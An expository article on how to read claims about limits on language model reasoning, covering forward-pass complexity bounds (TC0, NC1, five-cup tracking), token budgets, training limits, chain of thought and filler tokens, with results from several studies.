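# Forward-pass, token-budget and in-principle limits in claims about language model reasoning

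## What can a claimed ceiling on reasoning be a limit of?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue any text it receives. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as systems that write software and prove theorems. Researchers and critics have long made ceiling claims, which hold that a kind of model cannot solve a kind of task beyond some size or difficulty. Many of these claims have failed, while others rest on proofs. They are hard to sort because their wording often doesn't specify what is limited.

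Take a sentence that a sceptic might say: "Language models cannot track 100 rearrangements of five cups." Five different cups stand in a row, a list gives 100 moves such as "swap the second cup and the fifth", and the task is to name the order of the cups at the end. There are 120 possible orders. Theorists know the task as S5, after the mathematical name for the permutations of five things, and *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) describes it as the formal version of the cups-and-balls game. It is the standard example of a serial task, one whose steps depend on one another so that no fixed number of parallel rounds solves it at every size. (For the cups, that last part rests on a standard conjecture.)

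The sceptic's sentence can mean four things. A model may be unable to name the final order without first writing anything down. It may be unable to do so within a set number of words, though it would succeed with a longer answer. A particular model may fail at any length because its training never taught it a reliable method. Or the task may be beyond every language model, whatever its training and however long it runs. Evidence for one of these limits is often not evidence for another. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) gives the example of a student who fails a maths problem in the head but solves it immediately with pen and paper. Few teachers would conclude from the first attempt that the student cannot do the maths.

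### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how the transformer, the design behind essentially all large language models in use, produces a token. The model turns each input token into a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted mix of the numbers at earlier positions, and a further small calculation updates each position separately. After the last layer, the numbers at the last position determine one new token. This process is called a forward pass. The model's builders fix the number of layers in advance, for example at 32 or 80, and it does not change with the input.

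The new token joins the input and the model runs again to produce the next one. A longer input makes this calculation wider, because the model processes more positions in parallel, but not deeper. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Ceiling of a Task* that extra depth comes only from writing a token and reading it back. A model that names the final order of the cups at once must therefore process all 100 moves through the same stack of layers. Its answer may take five tokens, one for each cup, and so five passes, but that number doesn't grow with the list of moves, and a fixed number of passes is subject to the same kind of limit as one. A model that writes down the full order after every move does much less each time, because it only has to read the last order, apply one move and write the result. For 100 moves that comes to about 500 tokens. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers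 (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) trains models on this format, among others, using five objects, random swaps and the full order after each swap.

These intermediate tokens make up a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding answers that turn out right), to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models puts the length at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. These tokens take up room in the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself. Users can set a lower cap. A model that reaches the cap or the end of the window stops, sometimes before it has produced any visible answer, and OpenAI advises newcomers to reserve at least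 25,000 tokens. The token budget is the largest number of tokens a model may write on a task, whether the user, the test or the context window sets it.

Many models can also use tools. The model writes a command, an outside program such as a Python interpreter runs it, and the result enters the input as further tokens. With an interpreter, a short loop of code can track the cups. Whether that counts as the model tracking them depends on whether the claim was about the model alone or the model with an interpreter.

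### Four kinds of limit

A forward-pass limit restricts what a model can compute before it writes the next token. It applies to each pass separately, so it does not by itself show what a model can compute when it writes 500 tokens and reads them back. Users of the newest systems rarely encounter this limit in isolation. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects any request to set its reasoning effort to "none", so a tester cannot use that setting to see what the model does without a chain of thought.

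A token-budget limit is one that disappears when the model is allowed to write more. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, tested for such a limit by giving 150 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, to three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models with a cap of 2,048 tokens. Of the 450 Qwen responses, 49 broke off at the cap without a final answer, as did 5 of the 300 DeepSeek responses. When Yang and Hou reran the DeepSeek models with a cap of 8,192, no responses broke off. Of the five that had been cut off before, three were now right and two were wrong. An accuracy score at the lower cap would have counted all five as identical errors. Millière and Rathkopf argue on similar grounds that failure on a small budget is no reliable evidence that a model lacks an ability. But saying that a model only ran out of tokens predicts that it would succeed with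 a larger budget, and here that prediction was wrong in two cases out of five.

Those two wrong answers require a further category, the learned-behaviour limit, which is a limit of what a given trained model reliably does even with tokens to spare. The models had enough tokens to finish and did finish, but they were wrong on questions that nobody thinks are beyond all possible language models. Without this category, every failure that more tokens do not fix would look like a limit of language models in general. *LIFEBench* (2025), which tests whether models can write texts of a requested length, provides another example. Most of the models that missed its length targets stopped well short of the maximum output their makers allowed. A higher cap would not have helped them, because their training had not taught them to go on.

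An in-principle limit applies to every system of the stated kind, whatever its training and however long it runs. A single working system is enough to refute a claim of such a limit. Establishing the claim requires an argument about the whole class of systems, which no number of failed runs can replace.

### What the proofs are about

Most proofs about transformers concern expressivity, meaning whether some setting of a model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training) could compute the right answers. Whether training would find that setting is a separate question. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers to determine whether a string of eight bits holds an odd number of ones. Only 256 such strings exist, yet after training on 65,536 examples, the models' accuracy on those same examples was only 50 to 59 per cent. Altabaa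 and colleagues suspect the training process more than the architecture. They also trained models to check whether a given link appears in a list of links. The models failed when the training signal covered only the final answer, but learned the task when the question came before the list and the signal covered every link. A proof that a transformer could do something is therefore little evidence that a trained model will do it, but a proof that it could not is much stronger, since training only chooses among the possible settings.

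Two classes of problem recur in these proofs, polynomial time and TC0. Polynomial time contains the problems that an ordinary computer program can solve in a number of steps no larger than some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. TC0 contains the problems that highly parallel circuits of simple gates can solve, where some gates take a majority vote of their inputs. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the input size, but the longest chain of gates from input to output must stay the same length. Under the usual assumptions about numerical precision, one forward pass stays within TC0, while a transformer that may write polynomially many tokens can, with suitable weights, solve any polynomial-time problem. Every problem in TC0 is also in polynomial time, but whether the two classes are the same is an open question, as Kolaitis and Sengupta point out. If a task is in polynomial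 time, a forward-pass limit that rests only on the task being outside TC0 therefore depends on the unproven assumption that the classes differ.

The proofs also have to cover all input sizes at once, because at any one size a large enough model might store a table of answers, as Altabaa and colleagues note. The question is then whether one fixed model can solve the task at every size, and for the cups the expected answer is no. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) states that unless TC0 equals NC1, a class theorists believe is larger, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve S5 for ever longer lists, and the number of layers needed grows at least with the logarithm of the number of moves.

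The number of layers needed grows slowly with the number of moves, however. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for n moves, where ⌈log₂ n⌉ is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to at least n. For 100 moves that is seven doublings, and 4 × 7 + 5 = 33 layers. A slightly idealised transformer with 33 layers and the right weights can therefore tell in one pass whether any 100 moves leave the cups in a given order. With 80 layers, the depth of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the same formula covers more than 200,000 moves. So even a limit that holds for every fixed model may only affect lists far longer than any a user would type.

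A claimed ceiling can also apply to the worst case, meaning performance on the hardest inputs of a given size, or to the average case, meaning performance on inputs drawn at random. Theorems usually concern the worst case, while benchmarks measure the average case. Every one-pass model can fail at a task in the worst case even though one of them answers nearly all inputs correctly, as He and colleagues point out. The cup task is hard on average too. If the moves are random and involve only the 60 orders that an even number of swaps can produce, one-pass accuracy must fall towards 1 in 60, the rate of a blind guess, as the list grows (given the same conjecture about TC0). Average performance also depends on how the tester draws the inputs. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* has a variant in which each swap repeats the previous one with 90 per cent probability, and an average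 over such lists measures something different from an average over random ones. Kolaitis and Sengupta regard the step from worst-case theorems to the behaviour of real trained models as a central challenge for the field.

### A ceiling claim as a form with blanks

With these distinctions in hand, a ceiling claim can take the shape of a form:

> A model of kind ___, with training ___, which may write ___ tokens and use ___ as tools, scores below ___ per cent on task ___ when its inputs are drawn by ___ and are larger than ___.

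Published results on the tracking of five objects fill it in very differently. He and colleagues used the version with 60 orders, without tools.

| Model and training | Written before the answer | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer transformer, trained on the task | Nothing | Keeps track for about 8 moves | He and colleagues |
| Eight-layer transformer, trained on the task | Nothing | Keeps track for about 110 moves | He and colleagues |
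| Four-layer transformer, trained to write the result of each move | One result per move | 100% at every length tested, up to 128 moves | He and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B, a general reasoning model, with the rules explained in words | Its full chain of thought | 62% at 4 moves, 29% at 8 | He and colleagues |
| 33-layer transformer, weights given by a proof | Nothing | Correct on all lists of 100 moves | Merrill and Sabharwal |

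Any of the weaker rows can grow into a sweeping statement through omission. "A two-layer transformer that writes nothing first loses track after about eight moves" is a measurement. Drop the number of layers and the condition on writing, and it becomes "transformers lose track after about eight moves", which the second and third rows contradict. The Qwen3-32B row invites a different mistake. That model wrote its steps out and still did far worse than a tiny model with special training, so the blank that matters there is the one for training. (The comparison is not quite even, since Qwen3-32B had to read the effect of every move from a long description.)

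Even on a simple task, a claimed limit can depend on the token budget and on training. Altabaa and colleagues asked five commercial and open models whether at least half the bits in a string were ones. With reasoning switched off, none passed the 90 per cent mark at 128 bits, after correction for guessing. GPT-5 passed it with reasoning at the medium setting, and small transformers trained only on this task passed it at 256 bits in a single forward pass. The claim that GPT-5 cannot take a majority of 128 bits is therefore true or false depending on the token budget, and the claim that a transformer cannot do it in one pass is false, even though all five large models failed that way. A 2025 dispute about long puzzles also depended largely on the token budget. Omitting such conditions from a claim can just as easily overstate a model's ability, since a single success leaves most of them unspecified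 too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that one test result, whether a pass or a failure, does not settle whether a model has a capacity.

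## What can a model work out in one forward pass?

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only functions in TC0. Earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation relied on assumptions such as unlimited precision, which would let a single number hold an entire input. Real models store each number in 16 or 32 bits. Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length. That is enough to identify any position in the input (11 bits cover the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could read) but too little to pack a long input into a few numbers. The proof depends on this limit, which keeps the work spread across the positions.

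### From a stack of layers to a shallow circuit

The proof converts the transformer into a circuit of simple gates and derives the circuit's depth (the length of its longest chain of gates). Its main tool is the lookup table. Suppose some part of the model turns a value of c·log₂ n bits into another value, where c is a constant. There are only n^c possible input values, so a circuit can have one gate for each and still be polynomial in size. For n = 1,024 and c = 2, the table needs about n² gates, or roughly a million. NOT gates first invert the input bits. Each possible value then has an AND gate that switches on only for that value, and each output bit has an OR gate that switches on when the bit should be 1. The table therefore has depth three, whatever function it computes.

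With this tool the construction works its way up the stack:

1. Before the first layer, the numbers at each position depend only on the token and its place in the input. A lookup table of depth 3 produces them.
2. Attention needs a score for every pair of positions, which determines how much one position takes from the other. The score depends on two short values, so a table of depth 3 is again enough. The circuit has a separate table for each of the n² pairs, and all of them work at once.
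3. The model divides each score by the sum of the scores. A table cannot do the adding, because n numbers together have far too many bits. But threshold gates, which test whether at least k of their inputs are 1, can add n short numbers (with the usual rounding) in some fixed depth a. This is the step that requires TC0 and not a weaker class.
4. Another set of tables of depth 3 does the division and multiplies each result by the value at the other position. A second addition, again of depth a, gives the weighted mix.
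5. A last table of depth 3 performs the separate calculation at each position.

One layer therefore adds 9 + 2a to the depth, and a model with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)d. This depth does not depend on the input length n, and the number of gates grows only polynomially with n, so the circuits meet the definition of TC0.

That definition allows a separate circuit for each input length, so a family of unrelated circuits can encode answers that no computer program could find. Merrill and Sabharwal's main theorem rules this out for transformers whose component functions can be computed with very little memory, of the order of log n for an input of length n. A machine with that much memory can then print the right circuit for any n. They also proved a partial converse, that a transformer with 2d layers can read a description of any threshold circuit of depth d, together with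 an input, and return the circuit's output. The bound is therefore not a large overestimate, because a deep enough transformer can compute any function in TC0 when its prompt contains the right instructions.

Several familiar problems probably lie outside TC0, including solving systems of linear equations exactly, deciding whether a given grammar generates a given sentence, planning, and propositional satisfiability (whether some choice of true and false makes a logical formula true). Most of these results are conditional. The one for linear equations assumes that TC0 differs from polynomial time, and the one for satisfiability assumes that TC0 differs from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The case for the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, is firmer because Allender showed in 1999 that it lies outside a slightly stricter version of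 TC0.

The paper restricts this list to exact solutions on large enough inputs, and to a model that reads an input and gives one answer. Merrill and Sabharwal wrote that letting the model read its own earlier output "would violate our formal setup". Every reasoning model reads its own earlier output.

They also drew a broader conclusion, which they labelled as speculative. A transformer is shallow because it processes all positions at the same time, and that is also what makes it practical to train on a massive scale. Any equally parallel design would then have similar limits, and this could be an inherent weakness of scaling up language models. The argument is sound for what happens inside a pass. It does not cover a developer who scales up the number of passes as well. (Merrill and Sabharwal also considered that the restriction might help models to learn, though they had no evidence for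 it.)

### Why five cups are harder than four

Tracking five cups is far easier than solving linear equations, but it still appears to lie outside TC0. The reason is a theorem that Barrington proved in 1989 about NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input size. NC1 includes evaluating any logical formula built from "and", "or" and "not". Barrington showed that any computation in NC1 can be rewritten as a list of moves on five objects.

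Rearranging cups can compute "and". Suppose each move on a list is made only if a particular input bit is 1. One list performs a shuffle a if the answer to a yes-or-no question A is yes, and leaves the cups as they were if it is no. A second list does the same for a question B with a shuffle b. To compute "A and B", we run the list for A, the list for B, a version of the first list that undoes a, and a version of the second that undoes b. If either answer is no, the moves cancel and the cups end where they began. If both are yes, the cups go through a, b, undo a, undo b. With five cups, we can choose a and b so that this sequence produces a new shuffle of the same type instead of canceling. The final order therefore encodes "A and B", and the combined list can be used in a larger formula. Each level of nesting makes the list four times longer, so a formula with log₂ n levels needs about n²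 moves, which is polynomial in n.

With four cups, shuffles of the form "a, b, undo a, undo b" become more restricted with each level of nesting, and after three levels they always cancel. Mathematicians call such a system of rearrangements solvable, and He and colleagues list the tracking problems of all solvable systems among those in TC0. The TC0 bound therefore does not rule out that a transformer with suitable weights could track four cups through a list of any length in one pass. If a family of TC0 circuits could do the same for five cups, TC0 circuits could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. The five-cup limit rests on the conjecture that they are different.

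One version of the limit doesn't depend on a conjecture. If the numbers inside the model have a constant number of bits, however long the input, then a forward pass falls into a smaller class called AC0, whose circuits have no majority gates. Theorists have proved that such circuits cannot determine whether a long string holds an odd number of ones. On random strings, they beat a coin toss by at most a margin that shrinks almost exponentially with the length. The problem is easy in TC0, where a majority gate can count the ones. Real models do have a fixed number of bits per number, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that this number can be large relative to the inputs people use, and then the theorem sets no limit at those sizes. What one pass can do in theory therefore depends on the assumed number format as well as the number of layers.

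### Is the conjecture still open?

He and colleagues listed whether TC0 equals NC1 as an open question in September 2026. So much happened in complexity theory that autumn that their listing may be out of date.

The largest result came on 23 November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP differs from VNP. These two classes are algebraic relatives of P and NP, and the theorem shows that computing the permanent takes circuits of more than polynomial size when the gates can only add and multiply. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, explains why this doesn't resolve the open questions about ordinary complexity classes. Circuits that add and multiply could be much weaker than circuits that operate on bits, and the proof supplies no technique for separating classes defined by bit circuits, such as TC0 and NC1.

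Two days later Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed a consequence of another OpenAI proof, on matrix multiplication, that OpenAI had not pointed out. *AI-bewijs van OpenAI bevat mogelijk ongemerkt antwoord op vraag* (2026), from the Dutch news site WATTBA, reports his finding that the number of ordinary logic gates needed to tell whether a list contains a duplicate grows slightly faster than the list does. Daniel Weis wrote out the derivation the same day and checked it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. This is the first such bound for ordinary circuits on a problem of this kind, after some fifty years of attempts. But the bound counts gates without restricting depth. A wide circuit can find duplicates in constant depth by comparing all pairs at once, so the problem is inside TC0 and cannot separate TC0 from any larger class.

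No separation appears either in reports 280 to 327 of ECCC's *All reports in year 2026* (2026), the preprint list where complexity theorists usually announce such results. The latest of these reports is dated 21 November. P versus NP itself was still open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A proof that P differs from NP would show, without further assumptions, that one forward pass cannot solve satisfiability, because the version of TC0 that Merrill and Sabharwal use lies inside P. It would not settle whether one pass can solve the cups problem, because that problem is in NC1, which also lies inside P.

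The missing step can look smaller than it is. A threshold circuit of depth d needs at least roughly n^(1 + 1/c^d) wires, where c is about 2.41, to tell whether n bits contain an odd or even number of ones. In 2019 Chen and Tell proved that the same kind of bound for a task such as the five cups, with c arbitrarily close to 1, would be enough to show that TC0 and NC1 are different. By August 2026 nobody had published an improvement on 2.41.

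Most theorists expect TC0 and NC1 to differ, but such expectations have become less reliable. OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts that he lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97 to 95 per cent after the refutation, then raised it to 96 after the VP result. If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be equal, Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem would still hold, because it doesn't assume that they differ, but the five cups would no longer be an example of something outside the bound.

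### The ceiling of a task

A task outside TC0 defeats every one-pass model on some inputs, but that could mean one list in a billion. He and colleagues therefore ask how often a shallow computation can be right. Take all threshold circuits with depth at most d and at most n^s gates, and let them use random bits if that helps. The ceiling of a task is the highest accuracy that any of these circuits can reach on inputs of length n drawn from the task's distribution:

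> ceiling(n; d, s) = the largest value, over all such circuits C, of the probability that C(x) is the right answer for a random input x

d and s must be fixed before n is chosen, because a circuit that could grow freely at a given n could store all the answers.

A lemma shows that any procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times is itself a circuit of this kind, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. This holds however the model was trained, and whether each pass hands tokens or lists of numbers to the next. The lemma therefore also applies to models that loop through some of their layers a fixed number of times, or that refine a whole draft in a fixed number of rounds. A list of numbers can carry much more than a token can, which may reduce the number of passes a task requires but does not change whether that number has to grow with the input.

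He and colleagues distinguish three degrees of seriality. A task is inherently serial, in the worst-case sense, if no family of shallow circuits is right on every input. It is average-case serial if every shallow circuit fails on at least some fixed fraction of inputs once the inputs are long enough. It is maximally serial if shallow circuits can beat blind guessing only by a margin that shrinks faster than any power of 1/n, where n is the input length.

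Tracking tasks are good examples because two of them can have the same number of possible answers and still be at opposite ends of the scale. The last two rows assume that TC0 and NC1 differ.

| What each move does | Possible answers | Ceiling on long random lists | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns a dial with 60 positions (Z60) | 60 | 100% | Not serial |
| Makes an even rearrangement of four objects and turns a five-position dial (A4 × Z5) | 60 | 100% | Not serial |
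| Makes any rearrangement of five objects (S5) | 120 | Below 100% by a fixed amount | Average-case serial |
| Makes an even rearrangement of five objects (A5) | 60 | 1 in 60 | Maximally serial |

The dial is easy because only the total of the turns matters, not their order. S5, the full cup game, misses the highest degree for a related reason. A rearrangement is even or odd according to the number of swaps it takes, and a model can count the odd ones on the list in a single pass. It can then work out whether the final order is even or odd, which raises its chance of guessing that order from 1 in 120 to 1 in 60. A5 contains only even rearrangements, so the count doesn't narrow down the final order.

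Random lists of moves from A5 are as hard as the worst ones, because any list g₁, g₂, …, gₙ can be turned into a random list whose answer reveals the original answer. To do this, we draw random rearrangements h₀, h₁, …, hₙ from A5 and replace each move gᵢ with "undo hᵢ₋₁, then gᵢ, then hᵢ". When the new moves are applied in order, the h at the end of each move cancels against the "undo" at the start of the next. This leaves the original answer with "undo h₀" before it and hₙ after it, and whoever drew the h's can remove both. The new list is perfectly random, whatever the original was.

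Now suppose that a shallow circuit did slightly better than 1 in 60 on random lists. Someone could disguise a given list many times, run the circuit on all the copies at once, and compare the spread of the results with the circuit's known pattern of errors. He and colleagues show that only the right answer fits that pattern. All the copies run side by side, so the combined circuit is still shallow, and it is now right on every list, which the conjecture rules out. (Strictly, the statement for all sufficiently long lists needs a slightly stronger version of the conjecture. The usual version gives it for infinitely many lengths.)

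The limit on what a model can work out in one pass is no obstacle for many commercial uses. He et al. discuss Jev, a model presented in September 2026 that reads an input and returns probabilities for all possible answers in one pass. Its makers intend it for classifying messages, routing requests and extracting facts. One pass should be enough for such decisions, so a long chain of thought would only add cost. But Jev could do no better than guess on A5 once the lists were long enough.

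### Where trained models lose track

The theorem implies that accuracy must eventually fall but doesn't specify where. To find out, He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on A5 with lists of 8 to 128 random moves. The models output nothing before their answer. During training, the researchers supplied the correct running order at every position of the list so that a sparse training signal would not cause failures.

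Accuracy collapsed at 16 moves with two layers and at 64 with four, while a model with eight layers still scored 0.886 at 64. The two-layer model kept the running order right for the first 8 moves of a list, the four-layer model for about 30, and the eight-layer model for 110. The two-layer figure stayed the same however long the list was. So the models tracked the order correctly at the beginning of a list and then failed, rather than losing accuracy evenly throughout.

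The tracked stretch grew almost fourfold with each doubling of the layers, and its length was roughly twice the square of the number of layers. Three data points from small models are too few to establish a law, and theory would allow much faster growth.

A collapse at some length may come from training rather than the forward-pass limit, so it does not prove that a task lies outside TC0. Two other tasks in the table show the difference. At 128 moves, the models without a chain solved the 60-position dial completely but scored only 1 in 4 on A4 × Z5, although its ceiling is 100 per cent. They had found the part of the answer that counting gives and were guessing among the four remaining possibilities. A shallow circuit for the rest exists, but training did not find it.

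Merrill and Sabharwal suggested using transformers to test conjectures in complexity theory. If a model trained on a problem like A5 generalised perfectly to harder instances, that would hint that the problem is in TC0 after all. But a failure to generalise does not imply that the problem is outside TC0. The A5 models did not generalise, as the conjecture predicts, but neither did the A4 × Z5 models, for which the conjecture does not predict failure.

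The confusion is worse with general-purpose models. When He and colleagues described these tasks in words to Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters and allowed no useful chain of thought, none scored above 3 per cent on lists of 4 to 16 moves. The models did equally badly on the dial, which two or three layers of the right kind of counting should handle, so their failure on A5 was first a limit of learned behaviour, and the TC0 bound may not have contributed.

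### What more layers buy

No fixed number of layers is enough for all lists, but a circuit with a few more layers can handle much longer ones, because it doesn't have to work through the moves in order. Moves 51 and 52 have the same combined effect wherever the cups stand after move 50, so the circuit can combine them without first working out that position. With 100 moves, the first round combines neighbouring pairs and leaves 50 moves. Further rounds leave 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and then 1. This takes seven rounds, while combining the moves one at a time takes 99 steps.

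This is why the formula in Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper adds only four layers each time the list doubles in length. Going from 32 layers to 80 makes the longest list covered by the guarantee about four thousand times longer.

Trained models can also do better than the formula suggests. With eight layers it guarantees only a single move, whereas He and colleagues' eight-layer model tracked about 110. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the construction has to be right on every list and the experiment used random ones. But the formula gives a number of layers that is sufficient, which may not be the smallest number that works. Neither the TC0 theorem nor the formula can predict where a particular model will fail, because the theorem gives no length and the formula gives a conservative one.

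The cups are also a relatively easy case, because their moves can be combined in pairs, which puts the task in NC1. The harder problems on Merrill and Sabharwal's list include solving linear equations and satisfying a set of simple if-then rules. Both are among the hardest problems in polynomial time, at least in the exact form the paper considers. If a logarithmic number of layers were enough for rule systems of every size, it would also be enough, after a simple translation, for every problem in polynomial time, and few theorists expect that. More layers would still allow larger instances, but nobody knows a general construction for these harder problems that needs as few layers as the one for the cups.

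### Why filler adds width and not depth

Layers are hard to add after training, so researchers have tried to give models more computation before they answer by placing filler tokens between the question and the answer. These tokens contain nothing about the problem, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 300, though from the outside they resemble a chain of thought. They give the model more positions to work with, so it performs more arithmetic in total.

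Filler tokens differ from written reasoning because their content is fixed in advance. When a model writes "after move 12 the order is 3, 1, 5, 2, 4", that result becomes input to the first layer, and all the layers can build on it. If the next token is a dot regardless, only the layers above the one that computed a result can use it. The tenth layer can read the ninth layer's output at any earlier position, with or without dots. A calculation that needs 100 sequential layers therefore remains out of reach for a model with 80, even after 10,000 dots. In the circuit construction, filler adds more lookup tables in parallel, but the depth stays at 3 + (9 + 2a)d. The ceiling therefore also applies to models with filler, as He and colleagues point out, so long as the amount of filler is polynomial in the input length.

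Width can still be useful. To find out whether any two numbers in a list add up to 1,000, for example, a model could check different pairs at different filler dots and collect the results in a later layer. On parallel tasks like this, which one pass can solve in principle, filler can recover some of the benefit of a chain of thought.

Ryan Greenblatt found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45 per cent of a set of maths problems without a chain of thought, and 51 per cent when filler tokens were added before the answer. The gain is modest and comes from one model and one set of problems, but it suggests that forbidding a chain of thought does not necessarily reveal everything a model can do in one forward pass, because the score also depends on the number of tokens in the prompt. The gain is not evidence of additional depth. The simplest reading is that the model could work on parts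 of some problems in parallel, but had too few token positions to do so without the filler. The score alone cannot show what, if anything specific, the model computed at the filler positions.

### Frontier models without a chain

Tracking tasks, such as following cups, isolate serial depth, but few people use language models for them. Ward and colleagues (2026) tested models without a chain of thought on 43 benchmarks and expressed the result as a time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about three minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Across successive models it doubled every 373 days, with an uncertainty interval of 167 to 691 days.

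Three minutes is a long time horizon for a system that cannot write anything down, but it should not be translated into a number of serial steps. A person might take three minutes to add up a long column of figures, which a shallow circuit can do all at once, or to look up a fact that the model has memorised. The same person can follow a dozen cup moves in much less time, though the model's depth matters most for that task. A horizon over 43 benchmarks mixes knowledge, parallel work and serial work in proportions that depend on the benchmarks. It therefore measures how much useful work a model does in one pass, but is a poor measure of how many serial steps that work requires.

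Answer length also matters. A short answer adds only a few passes, which He and colleagues' lemma allows for. But if a task asks for a long answer, the model can use the early part as a chain of thought, even when the tester has told it not to reason. This affects a no-chain score least when the answer is a single number or letter.

The growth rate is much less certain than the horizon. The central estimate is that the horizon doubles every 373 days, but the interval runs from 1.4-fold to 4.5-fold growth per year. Getting from three minutes to an hour takes a little over four doublings, which would take about four and a half years at the central rate, two at the fast end and eight at the slow end. Outside testers cannot extend the series to GPT-6.2 Astra in the same way, because it does not run without reasoning.

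The TC0 bound doesn't imply that this growth has to stop at three minutes, or at an hour. Developers can add layers, and the unsolved A4 × Z5 task suggests that training can find better uses for the layers a model already has. If TC0 and NC1 differ, each new model will still lose track of five cups on some long enough list, but testers must measure how long that list has to be again for every model.

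## What do written steps add, and how many are needed?

A model that loses track of the cups in one pass can follow them to the end of the list if it writes down the order after each move. With the cups numbered 1 to 5 and standing in that order at the start, a chain of thought for four swaps looks like this:

| Move | Order the model writes |
|---|---|
| Swap second and fifth | 1, 5, 3, 4, 2 |
| Swap first and third | 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 |
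| Swap fourth and fifth | 3, 5, 1, 2, 4 |
| Swap second and fifth | 3, 4, 1, 2, 5 |

Suppose the model has written the first token of the last row and now needs the second. The token's position in the chain shows that it should give the second cup after the fourth move. One lookup finds that move, which puts the fifth cup into second place. Another lookup copies the fifth cup from the row above, a 4. Attention is well suited to lookups like these, and move 4,000 requires the same number of them as move 4. A few layers are therefore enough for lists of any length, as long as the model can tell the positions apart. Each order still depends on the one before it, but the model can now read the previous order from the written tokens.

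In principle the model could skip rows and write one for every second move, because the combined effect of two moves is still a fixed table. But when He and colleagues trained small transformers to write the order only after every k-th move, the models did no better than guessing. Only a chain with one entry per move solved the task. Training probably caused this failure, because a four-layer model in the same study tracked about 30 moves without a chain. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, had more success with a simpler task, deciding whether a string of up to 500 bits holds an odd number of ones. Their models still worked when the chain recorded only every third intermediate result.

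### What a chain of each length can do

Theorists express the length of a chain of thought as a function of the input length n. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out what a transformer with suitable weights can compute when it generates a number of tokens that is logarithmic, linear or polynomial in n.

Logarithmically many tokens add little. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a model with that many stays within L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory of the order of log n, which is relatively close to TC0. The gain is small because there are few possible chains. With a vocabulary of two tokens, there are only 1,024 chains of 10 tokens, so for an input of 1,024 tokens a circuit can examine every chain in parallel, checking whether each token is the one the model would have written next. Only the model's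 real chain passes all the checks, and the circuit reads the answer from it. For any fixed vocabulary, the number of possible chains is polynomial in n, so the circuit stays shallow. If the five cups lie outside TC0, no chain of logarithmic length can solve them for every list. (With a realistic vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible chains is about n¹⁷, so the argument is of little use for prompts of ordinary size.) For models with a fixed number of bits per number, Kolaitis and Sengupta list the corresponding result that logarithmically many tokens leave them in AC0.

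Linearly many written tokens are enough for a transformer to recognise every regular language, meaning any set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading from left to right. Tracking the cups takes such a machine with 120 states, one for each order. The proof assumes projected pre-norm, a slight generalisation of the rescaling step in standard transformers. As with the cups, the claim that this is a new ability relies on the usual conjectures. With linearly many tokens, the model can recognise only context-sensitive languages, which are roughly the problems that need no more memory than a fixed multiple of the input length.

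With polynomially many tokens and a somewhat broader version of the rescaling step, transformers can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* presents this as the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. A transformer can simulate a program that runs for t steps by writing about t tokens, which record the steps one by one. Conversely, if a transformer writes t tokens on an input of length n, an ordinary computer can simulate it in about t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The squares arise because the transformer attends to all the earlier tokens when it processes each new one. Transformers therefore cannot solve problems outside polynomial time with polynomially many tokens.

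In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a related theorem for circuits instead of programs, with a fixed number of bits per number, as in real hardware. They showed that T tokens are enough to reproduce any circuit with T gates. The model writes the output of one gate at a time and looks up the earlier outputs that the next gate needs. The researchers also trained transformers on tasks such as composing permutations and squaring a number repeatedly. The models needed only a few layers to succeed with a chain of thought, but without one they needed a very large number of layers or failed outright.

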